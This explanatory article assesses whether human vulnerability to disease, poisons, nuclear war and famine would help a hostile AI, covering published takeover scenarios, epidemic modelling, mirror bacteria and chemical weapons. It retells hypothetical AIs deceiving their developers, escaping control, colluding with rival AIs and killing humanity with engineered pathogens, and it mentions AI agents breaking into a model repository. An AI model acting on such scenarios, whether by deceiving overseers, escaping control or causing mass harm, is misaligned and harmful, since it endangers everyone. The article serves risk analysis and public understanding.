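# Human vulnerability to disease, chemicals, nuclear weapons and famine in a conflict with a hostile AI

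## Why human vulnerability matters in a conflict with a hostile AI

Disease, poison, nuclear explosions and hunger can each kill very large numbers of people. Machines do not catch diseases or eat food, and this difference has become part of the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence could defeat or destroy humanity. In that debate, a hostile AI is an AI system, or many copies of one acting together, that pursues goals against human interests and resists attempts to stop it.

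The conflict is hypothetical, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control, as Axios (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The vulnerabilities are real, however, and researchers have studied most of them for decades for reasons unrelated to AI. People dispute how much a hostile AI would gain from not sharing them. If human bodies and societies are fragile in ways that computers are not, an AI might not have to outfight anyone. But computers also depend on human labour, so an attack on the people who run power stations would also harm, to some degree, whatever those stations supply, including computers.

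### The argument in steps

The reasoning that makes human fragility look decisive runs as follows.

1. People need breathable air, food, health and a minimum of public order. They need them everywhere, so a single cause, such as a new infection or a run of failed harvests, could reach billions at once.
2. An AI does not need these things in the same way. It runs on chips, electricity and cooling.
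3. Some weapons would rebound on any human who used them. A government that released a contagious disease would expect it to reach its own soldiers and voters, and this is a reason for restraint. A machine has no body to infect, so the same weapon might be usable by a machine.
4. An AI too weak to beat the world's armed forces might therefore still win, by attacking what people need in order to live.

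Each step of the argument rests on factual assumptions. Whether one cause could reach billions of people depends on how far a lethal epidemic spreads before people change their behaviour, whether poisons do harm far from where they are released, and how many people would starve after a nuclear war or an industrial breakdown. The argument also omits capability and motive. An AI would have to make and deliver such a weapon, or get people to do so, and a side that can ruin its opponent may gain more by threatening to do it than by doing it.

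The weakest part of the argument is probably the phrase "in the same way". A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, objects that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). Current AI systems depend on people to run the power plants that supply their electricity and to make and fit replacement parts. If everyone died tomorrow, the machines would stop working too, perhaps after some delay.

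This objection fails if AI becomes what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, calls self-sufficient. In an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, can keep growing without human thought or labour. Her test is whether the AI systems could maintain themselves and their power plants if a plague killed everyone.

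A plague is safe for an AI to use only once it controls something like a full industrial economy, and an AI with its own mines and robot factories is probably strong enough to win by other means. A weak AI has the most need for a shortcut, but it would not survive the deaths of the workers it depends on. An AI between these extremes could try to disable human resistance while leaving enough workers alive, but that would take much more precision than mass killing.

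Human restraint is also less reliable than the third step implies. Some groups have wanted everyone dead, and an attacker might believe that a private vaccine would protect its own side. The argument therefore overstates both how reluctant humans are to use a contagious weapon and how freely a machine could use one.

### Attack, misuse and accident

An AI can be involved in a catastrophe that it did not choose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The first class covers events in which nobody did. In the other four, the intention lay with states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself, in that order. An intention to kill some people counts even if the deaths go far beyond the target, much as the law still treats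 a killing as murder when the bullet hits a bystander instead. The five classes cover every case, and a case that fits more than one is assigned to the earliest in the list.

A story illustrates each class, and some of the vulnerabilities appear in unexpected classes. The unintentional case involves famine. Robots come to dominate the economy and then politics, solar panels and other machine infrastructure become more profitable than farms, and most people starve though no one intended it. In the story about states, governments program their red lines into fleets of autonomous drones, and one automatic reprisal triggers another. In another story, a robotics company at war with governments has a pathogen and hopes to use a vaccine for its own staff as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails and most humans die. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse their attack in a simulated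 world until they have removed the plan's points of failure.

Only the last story describes an attack by a hostile AI itself. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humans sides with them, and together they win the world war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly under machine rule. The AIs exterminate them later, after building a robot economy that no longer needs people, and by then human vulnerability to disease or hunger hardly matters.

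Under the sorting rule, a catastrophe planned by an AI can be classified by the intentions of the people it deceived. If a hostile AI deceived two governments into a nuclear exchange, the war would count as omnicide by states, because each government intended to kill. If it tricked a laboratory worker into making something dangerous, the result would fall in the last class, because the worker intended no harm. To judge whether human fragility gives an AI an advantage, it is more useful to ask who gains from the outcome and who must survive it. A terrorist who uses an AI system needs only to do damage, and an accident serves nobody's plan. A hostile AI with aims beyond destruction needs its computers to keep running afterwards, which limits the human weaknesses it can exploit.

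### Takeover, collapse and extinction

Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Each of these can happen without the others.

- Takeover means that an AI gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not it kills anyone.
- Collapse means the breakdown of states, industry and trade over most of the world, with survivors.
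- Extinction means the death of every human, or of so many that the rest cannot sustain the species.

An AI could take over a rich and populous world. It could also cause a collapse and lose its own data centres in the process. In principle, it could even cause extinction without a takeover, if the machines stopped working soon after the last people who maintained them died. The term "omnicide" can cover both collapse and extinction. Killing 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would mean killing almost all humans, yet it would leave 83 million alive, roughly the population of Germany.

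The outcomes also differ in what an attacker must do. To cause extinction, it must reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines. Collapse requires only that enough essential systems fail together, and takeover may require no deaths at all if people surrender. Evidence that some weapon could kill a third of humanity would therefore be highly relevant to the risk of collapse, much less relevant to the risk of extinction, and almost irrelevant to who ends up in control.

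### Three published scenarios

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *AI could defeat all of us combined* on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He set aside why AIs might attack and argued that they could win through sheer numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. He supposed that training the first human-level system, around 2036, would take about 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations a second. The hardware used for training could then run some 300 million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population, and the AIs could earn money to rent more machines. People could switch the servers off, so the AIs would first need sites safe from shutdown, which human allies might buy or rent for them. From there they could build military equipment, break into computers worldwide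 or develop powerful weapons.

Biological weapons appear in Karnofsky's essay only as an example, and his conclusion would stand without them. He does not work out how machines would manage in a world without people. He has less need to, because he defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and the last two would leave human workers in place. He does assume that the AIs would cooperate. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, objected that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might break up the alliance.

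*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American AI company, with two endings. In the darker ending, the company races a Chinese rival and ignores signs that its AI is deceiving it. By the end of 2027 the AI could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it makes itself indispensable to business and government instead. A year later, factories it directs are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humans' expense and are replaced by a common successor. In mid-2030, when the robot economy runs short of land, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

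The disease in *AI 2027* is almost perfectly lethal, but the AI also uses drones, which suggests that the team did not expect infection alone to reach everyone. By that stage the AI needs nothing from people. The team's short summary of the scenario places the attack after the AI has built "a sufficient number of robots". The scenario's dates have held up less well than its reasoning. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

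The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells the story of an AI called Sable. It escapes from its developer, gathers money and computing power, and begins to fear that rival laboratories will build a competitor. It wants to weaken humanity but still depends on human industry. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable creates a pandemic that only its own copies can treat effectively, so that it can choose whom to save. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months. The illness returns, robots fill the jobs of the dead, and resistance to automation disappears. Sable later redesigns itself to be far more capable. Humans then go extinct, probably because they are deliberately killed, but possibly as a side effect of heat from Sable's power plants or of machinery that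 blocks the sunlight.

The disease in this scenario is deliberately slow and selective, because a quick and total plague would have wrecked the infrastructure that Sable runs on. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. They say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the AI's expansion from the plausible ones.

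The three stories give the vulnerability argument limited support, because none of them shows a weak AI winning by killing everyone. Karnofsky's AIs win by numbers and resources. The AI in *AI 2027* kills people because they are in its way, after it has already taken over. Sable is the only weak AI of the three. It uses disease to make up for its weakness, but it needs most people to stay alive for the time being. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* proposes a similar order of events, in which an AI first gains control of a country, then acquires robots, and uses biological weapons last.

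The writers and their critics disagree more deeply about defence. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that death by biological attack is far from certain if the defenders also have technology well beyond today's. He proposed, among other things, that individuals should have AI systems loyal to them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied on the forum LessWrong that in the scenario's darker ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, arguing that securing the internet and the laboratories would only make a superintelligence look for another channel. That may be right about an AI without practical limits, but the argument is weaker if the AI is still short of allies, time or equipment, which is when human fragility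 was supposed to help it most.

### The debate in autumn 2026

These scenarios reached a general audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Newspapers and broadcasters tried to explain how software could kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *How AI could put humanity at risk* that Coxon himself conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

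Estimates of the probability varied widely. Axios collected figures from 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to 10 to 20%, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who called all such numbers gut guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates also covered different outcomes. Hubinger meant the death of all humans, while the 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was for a "catastrophic outcome". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP report carried by Prothom Alo.

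Some critics suspected the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies to recruit. Others noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both expected to sell shares to the public, and that making a product seem frightening also makes it seem powerful. Such motives are more plausible for a company than for an employee who has just resigned, and they do not settle whether the claim is true.

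A larger group took the danger seriously but attributed it to people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that a future AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or might persuade people to start a nuclear war. He stressed that current systems do not raise this fear, and that human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (The Straits Times, 2026) likewise put bioterrorism by humans first and reported that chatbots cannot create a biological weapon by themselves. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause nuclear weapons to be used, because of the safeguards around them. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia hozza el a világvégét?* (2026), a Hungarian version of an Associated Press story, reported that some experts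 considered even the milder fear of AI seizing the whole internet remote from reality. It said that attacks on power, water and banking could kill people without ending humanity.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already made this objection in the title of their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which appears on a reading list from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The objection is fair when applied to the overall forecast, since nobody can check in good time whether everyone will die, but it is weaker against the forecast's parts. How far epidemics spread and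 whether a power grid can run unattended are ordinary empirical questions.

The other objection came from Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science. Soares had suggested to Scripps News that an AI might work in an automated laboratory, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had suggested that it might trick a person into doing the work. Xing replied that a design is not enough to build something biological, because sequence, temperature and order all matter and one misplaced piece can make the whole thing fail. Otherwise, he said, drug design would be easy. Soares and Larsen can answer that they have in mind a system far more capable than any human virologist, but better planning does not remove the need for experiments or let an attacker predict how a new infection will behave among people.

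## Pathogens: how far a lethal epidemic can reach

An infection multiplies without further effort by the attacker because every patient can infect others, whereas doubling the damage from bombs takes roughly twice as many bombs. If each case infected three others and each round took a week, simple tripling would exceed the world's population in the twenty-first round, after about five months. No other weapon lets an attacker with so few resources reach so many people, which is why disease comes up so often in discussions of an AI that is hostile but still weak.

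Real epidemics slow down long before the tripling is complete, because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. An attacker also loses control of an epidemic once it is spreading, and how far it goes depends partly on how the people in its path respond.

### The final-size equation

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. In the simplest model, R0 alone determines how far an epidemic goes. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Then

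z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives an equation for z, the share of a population that catches a disease. In a population of N people, z·N catch it, and each passes it on R0 times on average, counting transmissions to people who have already had it. That makes R0·z·N transmissions, or an average of R0·z per person. If transmissions land at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0·z). The people who receive none are the share 1 − z who escape infection, so 1 − z = exp(−R0·z).

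Because z appears on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to guess a value for z and correct it repeatedly. For an R0 of 2, a first guess of z = 1 makes the right-hand side 0.865. Putting each result back in gives 0.823, 0.807, 0.801 and eventually 0.797, so about 80% of people catch the disease. For an R0 of 3, the answer is about 94%.

The equation also has the solution z = 0, which corresponds to an outbreak that stays small, and the larger solution exists only when R0 is above 1 (*Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size when the next-generation matrix M is only partially known*, 2026). Even a very contagious disease can therefore die out by chance if its first few carriers infect nobody.

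Deaths equal infections multiplied by the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. The table uses an assumed rate of 50%, far above that of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza, and a world population of 8.2 billion, slightly below today's total.

| R0 | Share infected | Deaths | Left alive | Of whom never infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.4 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.4 billion |
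| 2 | 80% | 3.3 billion | 4.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 3.9 billion | 4.3 billion | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion | 57 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion | 370,000 |

With an R0 of 3, the disease would kill about 3.9 billion people. This would be by far the deadliest event in human history, and governments and industry could plausibly fail. About 4.3 billion people would remain, roughly the world's population in the late 1970s.

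Above an R0 of 3, extra contagiousness adds few deaths because nearly everyone already catches the disease, so the death toll depends mainly on the fatality rate. The last column matters more for extinction. A disease with an R0 of 3 that killed everyone who caught it would still leave almost half a billion people alive. R0 has to reach about 10, a little below the usual estimates for measles, before the model leaves just hundreds of thousands alive. The model assumes that everyone on Earth mixes with everyone else.

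### What the equation leaves out

The equation does not account for changes in behaviour as people die. In practice, people stay at home, and governments close schools and borders. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* gives an example in which the reproduction number would be 1.8 if nobody reacted, enough to infect 73% of the population. With a moderate reaction, the simulated epidemic infected about 52%, as if the reproduction number had been 1.4. People would probably react far more strongly to a disease that killed half of the people it infected.

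Isolation and prior immunity also reduce the total number of infections. Remote communities and closed islands do not mix with the rest of the world. If a third of the population were already immune, a disease with an R0 of 3 would spread among everyone else like one with an R0 of 2, and 53% of the whole population would catch it instead of 94%. People would lack most of that protection against a pathogen unlike any they had met before.

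Differences between people can make an epidemic smaller or larger. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. When susceptibility varies, the most susceptible people catch the disease early and those who remain are harder to infect. But differences in how many contacts people have can make the final outbreak larger than it would be in a uniform network, depending on whether R0 is above or below a threshold, according to *Heterogeneity can markedly increase final outbreak size in the SIR model* (2023).

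The effects of an epidemic depend on the ages of the people it kills as well as their number. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, while the influenza of 1918 killed unusually many young adults. For the same number of deaths, a disease that kills young adults does more harm to farms, hospitals and power stations, and leaves fewer people able to have children.

The equation already assumes no response, so late detection cannot push infections above its figure. The longer a disease spreads unnoticed, the fewer infections a response can prevent, and the closer the real outcome comes to the one in the table.

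Some omissions make the table too optimistic. If immunity fades, survivors can catch the disease again. If the pathogen also lives in animals or soil, people can catch it without meeting an infected person. An epidemic can also kill people who are never infected. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes a "wildfire" scenario in which one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power and policing until civilisation collapses. The fatality rate would rise in such conditions, because many patients who would have recovered in a working hospital would die at home without clean water.

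For a disease that spreads only between people and leaves its survivors immune, the equation is therefore fairly close to an upper limit on infections, but not on deaths.

### Lethality and alarm

A common argument holds that the deadliest diseases limit their own spread. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina made a biological version of it in a newsletter that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She wrote that viruses tend to be either highly lethal or highly contagious. Ebola can kill up to 90% of patients but needs close contact to spread, whereas measles, the most contagious virus known, kills relatively few. She considers this trade-off very hard, but not impossible, to get around.

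The other version concerns behaviour. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of biosecurity at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested to 80,000 Hours that the world might have contained COVID-19, which killed millions, if it had been much more lethal, because people would then have done whatever was necessary. SARS, a related coronavirus that spread in 2003, was about ten times as deadly, and countries such as South Korea contained it.

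The comparison is suggestive, but the two diseases also differed in when patients were infectious. SARS patients were most infectious after they had become visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them in time. People with COVID-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms. Fear helped against SARS, but it would probably have helped less if the disease had been harder to detect.

HIV shows that a highly lethal pathogen can still spread widely if it kills slowly. Without treatment it kills nearly everyone it infects, but this takes years, and carriers can infect others for most of that time. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that HIV had circulated for well over 50 years before anyone discovered it in the 1980s. It did not spread through the air, which limited its reach. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar "stealth" scenario, in which an infection with a long incubation period and no early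 symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone reacts.

A silent infection might well reach an enormous number of people, but it would go unnoticed until nearly everyone had it only if surveillance were poor and the disease progressed at an unusually similar speed in each person. If a billion people carried an infection that usually killed after two years, some of them would fall ill much sooner, and doctors would have thousands of unexplained deaths to investigate while most of the world was still uninfected. Laboratories can also identify an unfamiliar virus far faster than they could in the 1980s.

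The precautions that slow an epidemic also keep people away from work. If staff at water plants and food depots are frightened enough to stay at home, deaths from failed services can offset some of the lives saved. This problem was fairly easy for governments in 2020, because most essential workers were young enough to face little danger from COVID-19. With a fatality rate of 50%, governments would need to protect those workers well enough that they still came to work.

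### The historical record

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and 60% of its people within about five years, though historians still argue over the figure. Fleas and rodents carried much of the infection, so plague could spread without the chain of human contacts that the equation describes. European populations took well over a century to recover, but farming, towns and governments continued.

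The epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas after 1492 were worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90% of the indigenous population. Indigenous people had no prior immunity to the diseases that colonists brought, and the losses came from repeated epidemics over several generations, alongside war, forced labour and the loss of land. This is the best evidence that disease can contribute to the near-destruction of whole societies. Yet millions of people survived, even with an invading power taking advantage of the epidemics.

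Pandemics since 1900 have killed much smaller shares of the population. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or between 1 and 5% of the world's population. COVID-19 officially killed about seven million people, and estimates based on excess deaths are two to four times that number, or at most about 0.4% of humanity. But it reached almost every country within months, which the Black Death could not have done. Modern travel has made epidemics spread faster, while medicine has made them less deadly. A pathogen for which no treatment existed would still spread quickly, and medicine would do little to reduce the deaths.

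ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that disease contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008. Snyder-Beattie mentioned that several frog species have died out because of fungal infections that persist in their surroundings. A disease that lives in only one species tends to fade as its victims become scarce, because the last survivors rarely meet. But the fungus that kills frogs survives in water and in other amphibians that tolerate it better, so it can go on infecting a species until none are left. Humans are in a better position than a frog species confined to a few mountain streams, because they live on every continent and can work out what is killing them.

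ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the primary cause of human extinction. Such a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of those it reached. Past pandemics are weaker evidence about deliberately altered pathogens, because evolution favours spread rather than lethality and nobody selected past diseases for the harm they could do. Published estimates for engineered pathogens therefore vary widely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues called the likelihood of full extinction "extremely low" in a 2017 paper, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Both figures are judgements, because no set of past cases could settle the question.

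### Contagious weapons and self-restraint

The Soviet Union built contagious weapons despite the risk that they would spread back to its own population, which should have deterred any sensible government. Snyder-Beattie said that tens of thousands of scientists worked in its biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The programme took perhaps as much as 1% of the defence budget, and much of the money went into smallpox, which is highly contagious.

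He agreed that the danger of blowback is a strong argument against using such weapons, but gave two reasons why it did not stop the programme. First, Soviet planners seem to have wanted a weapon to retaliate with after a nuclear attack, when most reasons for restraint would already be gone. Second, the programme's institutes wanted funding for biology and competed to produce the nastiest results, whether or not anyone could say what the results were for. Many of the staff did not know they were working on weapons.

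Soviet biological weapons also endangered the Soviet Union itself. During one test at sea, a smallpox weapon reached a fishing boat, and the authorities had to quarantine and vaccinate people when the boat came into port. According to Snyder-Beattie, the US State Department has publicly said it believes Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes today.

This weakens the contrast between humans who dare not use contagious weapons and machines that could. A state of 280 million people invested heavily in a smallpox weapon that could have killed a great many of them. But it never used smallpox in war, so this shows only that the risk to its own people did not prevent development. That risk may still strongly discourage use, and a hostile AI that needed no human workers would lack that restraint.

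### Mirror bacteria

The diseases above all have to get past an immune system that evolved to fight things like them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, December 2024) warned that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might not have to, and argued that nobody should create them. Some of the 38 scientists who wrote it had hoped to make such organisms one day, and most had begun as sceptics about the danger.

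Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and every molecule would have to be reversed at once, but a laboratory might eventually be able to.

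Immune defences depend largely on shape. Receptors on immune cells recognise a bacterium because parts of it fit them, and a mirror-image part may fit no better than a left hand fits a right glove. The body might also struggle to make antibodies, because it usually has to cut foreign proteins into pieces first and display the pieces to other cells. Adamala and colleagues report that individual mirror proteins resist cutting in experiments and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the patient.

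Animals and plants also rely on recognition by shape, so the same organism might infect many species. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Snyder-Beattie compared the result to a world in which everyone had no immune system and could catch a lethal infection from dust blown off a diseased tree. It would be the closest human equivalent of the fungus that kills frogs. The final-size equation would be of little use in such a case, because people would not have to infect one another. Avoiding other people would not protect them, although good respirators might for a time.

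Each link in this reasoning is uncertain. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports the views of experts who met in London in January 2025. They noted that if immune cells cannot grip a bacterium, it may also be unable to grip the cells it would need to invade, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. It would also find less to eat, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. But the body contains some nutrients with no handedness, and the experts thought that even a little growth could be harmful.

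Survival outdoors is even harder to predict. Snyder-Beattie expected mirror bacteria to have a large advantage inside an animal but a doubtful one in soil, where they would be short of food and unable to exchange useful genes with other bacteria. He imagined them present in trace amounts almost everywhere, but not dominating the microbial world. How fast they would spread is also unknown. Bacterial diseases that infect only plants can take more than a year to cross an orchard, but insects and human travel could carry mirror bacteria much faster. Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at probably more than 10% but not necessarily more than 80%.

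A workshop in Washington in September 2025 did not narrow the range. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that individual participants said "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking". They wanted to know how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror cells, whether such cells could survive in nature and whether anything would eat them. Tests with single mirror molecules could safely answer part of this, but a full answer would require making the organism, which would create the potential threat that the research is meant to help avoid.

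Experts also disagree about treatment, though less than it first appears. The experts in London thought that some existing antibiotics would work. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the options as limited to a few drugs, with no vaccine ready and no guarantee against resistance. Both accept that no one could treat whole ecosystems. Snyder-Beattie added that if the United States devoted its entire antibiotic production to treatment, including the part for farm animals, it could protect perhaps 10% of its population, and those people would need the drugs every day for life. They would also depend on factories and power stations to keep supplying the drugs while crops failed.

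### Where research restraint stands

Mirror bacteria do not exist. WHO considers them at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The British roundtable was more doubtful, putting them "decades" away and judging that they would be extremely difficult to make, if it was possible at all. These estimates are for human scientists, and an AI that greatly accelerated biology would shorten them by an unknown amount.

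Funders' attitudes to mirror life have changed quickly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two university projects that aimed to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By July 2026, no research group was known to be working towards a mirror organism (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, notes that several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its list of research open to misuse.

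The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief of March 2026, also calls for agreed "red lines" well before mirror life is feasible. In July RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating it. The strategy focuses on prevention because, according to RAND's *Mirror Life* page, once one viable organism exists, the knowledge needed to copy and modify it could spread too quickly to contain. The usual approach of watching a technology and regulating its harms as they appear would come too late.

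Most of this is still voluntary. Two of the scientists behind the 2024 warning wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint among researchers was not enough and that governments had to turn it into lasting policy. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules and for screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The Economist has proposed limits on AI systems that could help with mirror-life research, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

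Scientists do not agree on which intermediate step towards a mirror organism should be off limits. Hardly anyone wants to ban individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The Government Office for Science's experts warned that a ban on all mirror research would deprive Britain of benefits and leave it less able to manage the risks. But some of the work on mirror molecules brings a mirror organism closer, as does separate work on building ordinary cells from scratch.

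The summary of RAND's strategy, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, lists three groups who might create mirror life anyway: people who reject the warnings, people who think they can control the risk, and people who mistake mirror life for a weapon they could control. Evidence might correct all three errors, so RAND recommends openness and shared risk assessments, especially with China. A hostile AI that no longer needed people or crops would not be making an error, so persuasion would not work on it. Restraint by scientists would still hinder it, because it would have to complete every step that laboratories left undone, with real materials and repeated experiments, before anyone noticed.

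## Chemical agents: why their harm stays local

Chemical weapons can kill thousands of people in an afternoon. Unlike a contagious pathogen, though, a poison does not reproduce, and the people it harms do not pass it on. An attacker who wants more victims has to make more of it and deliver it to them.

### Proportional and multiplying harm

Suppose that one unit of an imaginary poison, released in a town, harms 1,000 people. A second unit released in the same place adds little, because most of the people there have already breathed the poison or fled. To harm another 1,000, the attacker has to take the second unit to a second town. If N is the number of people harmed and Q is the quantity delivered, then roughly

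N = k·Q

where k is the number of people that each unit harms. The value of k depends on how toxic the substance is, how crowded the place is, the weather, and how many people are indoors. A more toxic substance raises k, but ten times as many victims still require about ten times as much material.

The table sets this beside the simple tripling described earlier, starting from a single case.

| People harmed | Units of poison needed | Rounds until the infection adds that many cases at once |
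|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 19 |

An epidemic harms ten times as many people after about two more rounds of infection, with no further effort from the attacker, whereas a poison attack on that scale takes ten times the material and probably roughly ten times the vehicles and helpers.

Poisons also become more dilute as they spread. When a cloud doubles in width, length and height, its volume grows eightfold and its concentration falls to an eighth. Many substances break down as well. One that lost half its strength every hour would have less than a thousandth left after ten hours. People who claim that a stockpile could "kill everyone on Earth" usually divide it by a lethal dose, which assumes that every dose reaches a different person and none drifts away or breaks down.

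The value of k tends to fall as an attack grows, because an attacker chooses the most crowded and least protected targets first. Deaths can rise faster than the quantity of agent for a while if there are more casualties than hospitals can treat, but this does not spread the harm to other cities.

A larger attack is also harder to hide. If each shipment had an independent 10% chance of discovery, ten shipments would all escape notice about 35% of the time, and a hundred would do so less than once in 30,000 attempts. If the shipments were unconnected, one discovery might not expose the rest, but it would still alert the authorities.

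Some chemicals, such as lead from petrol, have reached almost everyone. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2021 that ending the use of leaded petrol in cars would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. But reaching so many people took decades of steady supply from a worldwide industry, and most people who breathed the lead survived. A chemical could also do global harm without poisoning anyone, as in RAND's scenario of manufactured greenhouse gases that overheat the planet.

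### The casualty record

The First World War was the largest chemical war so far. According to Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), puts the deaths at nearly 100,000. Several of the world's leading industrial powers had put thousands of scientists to work on gas, but it caused about 1% of the war's 9 to 10 million deaths.

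Gas was much deadlier when soldiers were surprised and unprotected. The first big attack, at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, killed more than 1,000 unprepared soldiers and wounded about 4,000, so roughly one in five casualties died. Over the whole war about one in fourteen died, partly because of masks. The British army had a crude protective hood within three months of Ypres, and in 1916 it introduced a respirator that worked against most of the gases in use. The share of deaths also fell because some later gases injured far more people than they killed. Civilians near the front had less protection, and Fitzgerald thinks the official count of about 5,200 civilian casualties is much too low.

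The attack at Ypres also opened a gap of six kilometres in the French line. The gas cleared this ground for a few hours, but the German army had no large force ready to advance and hold it. Within days the two sides faced each other from the same positions.

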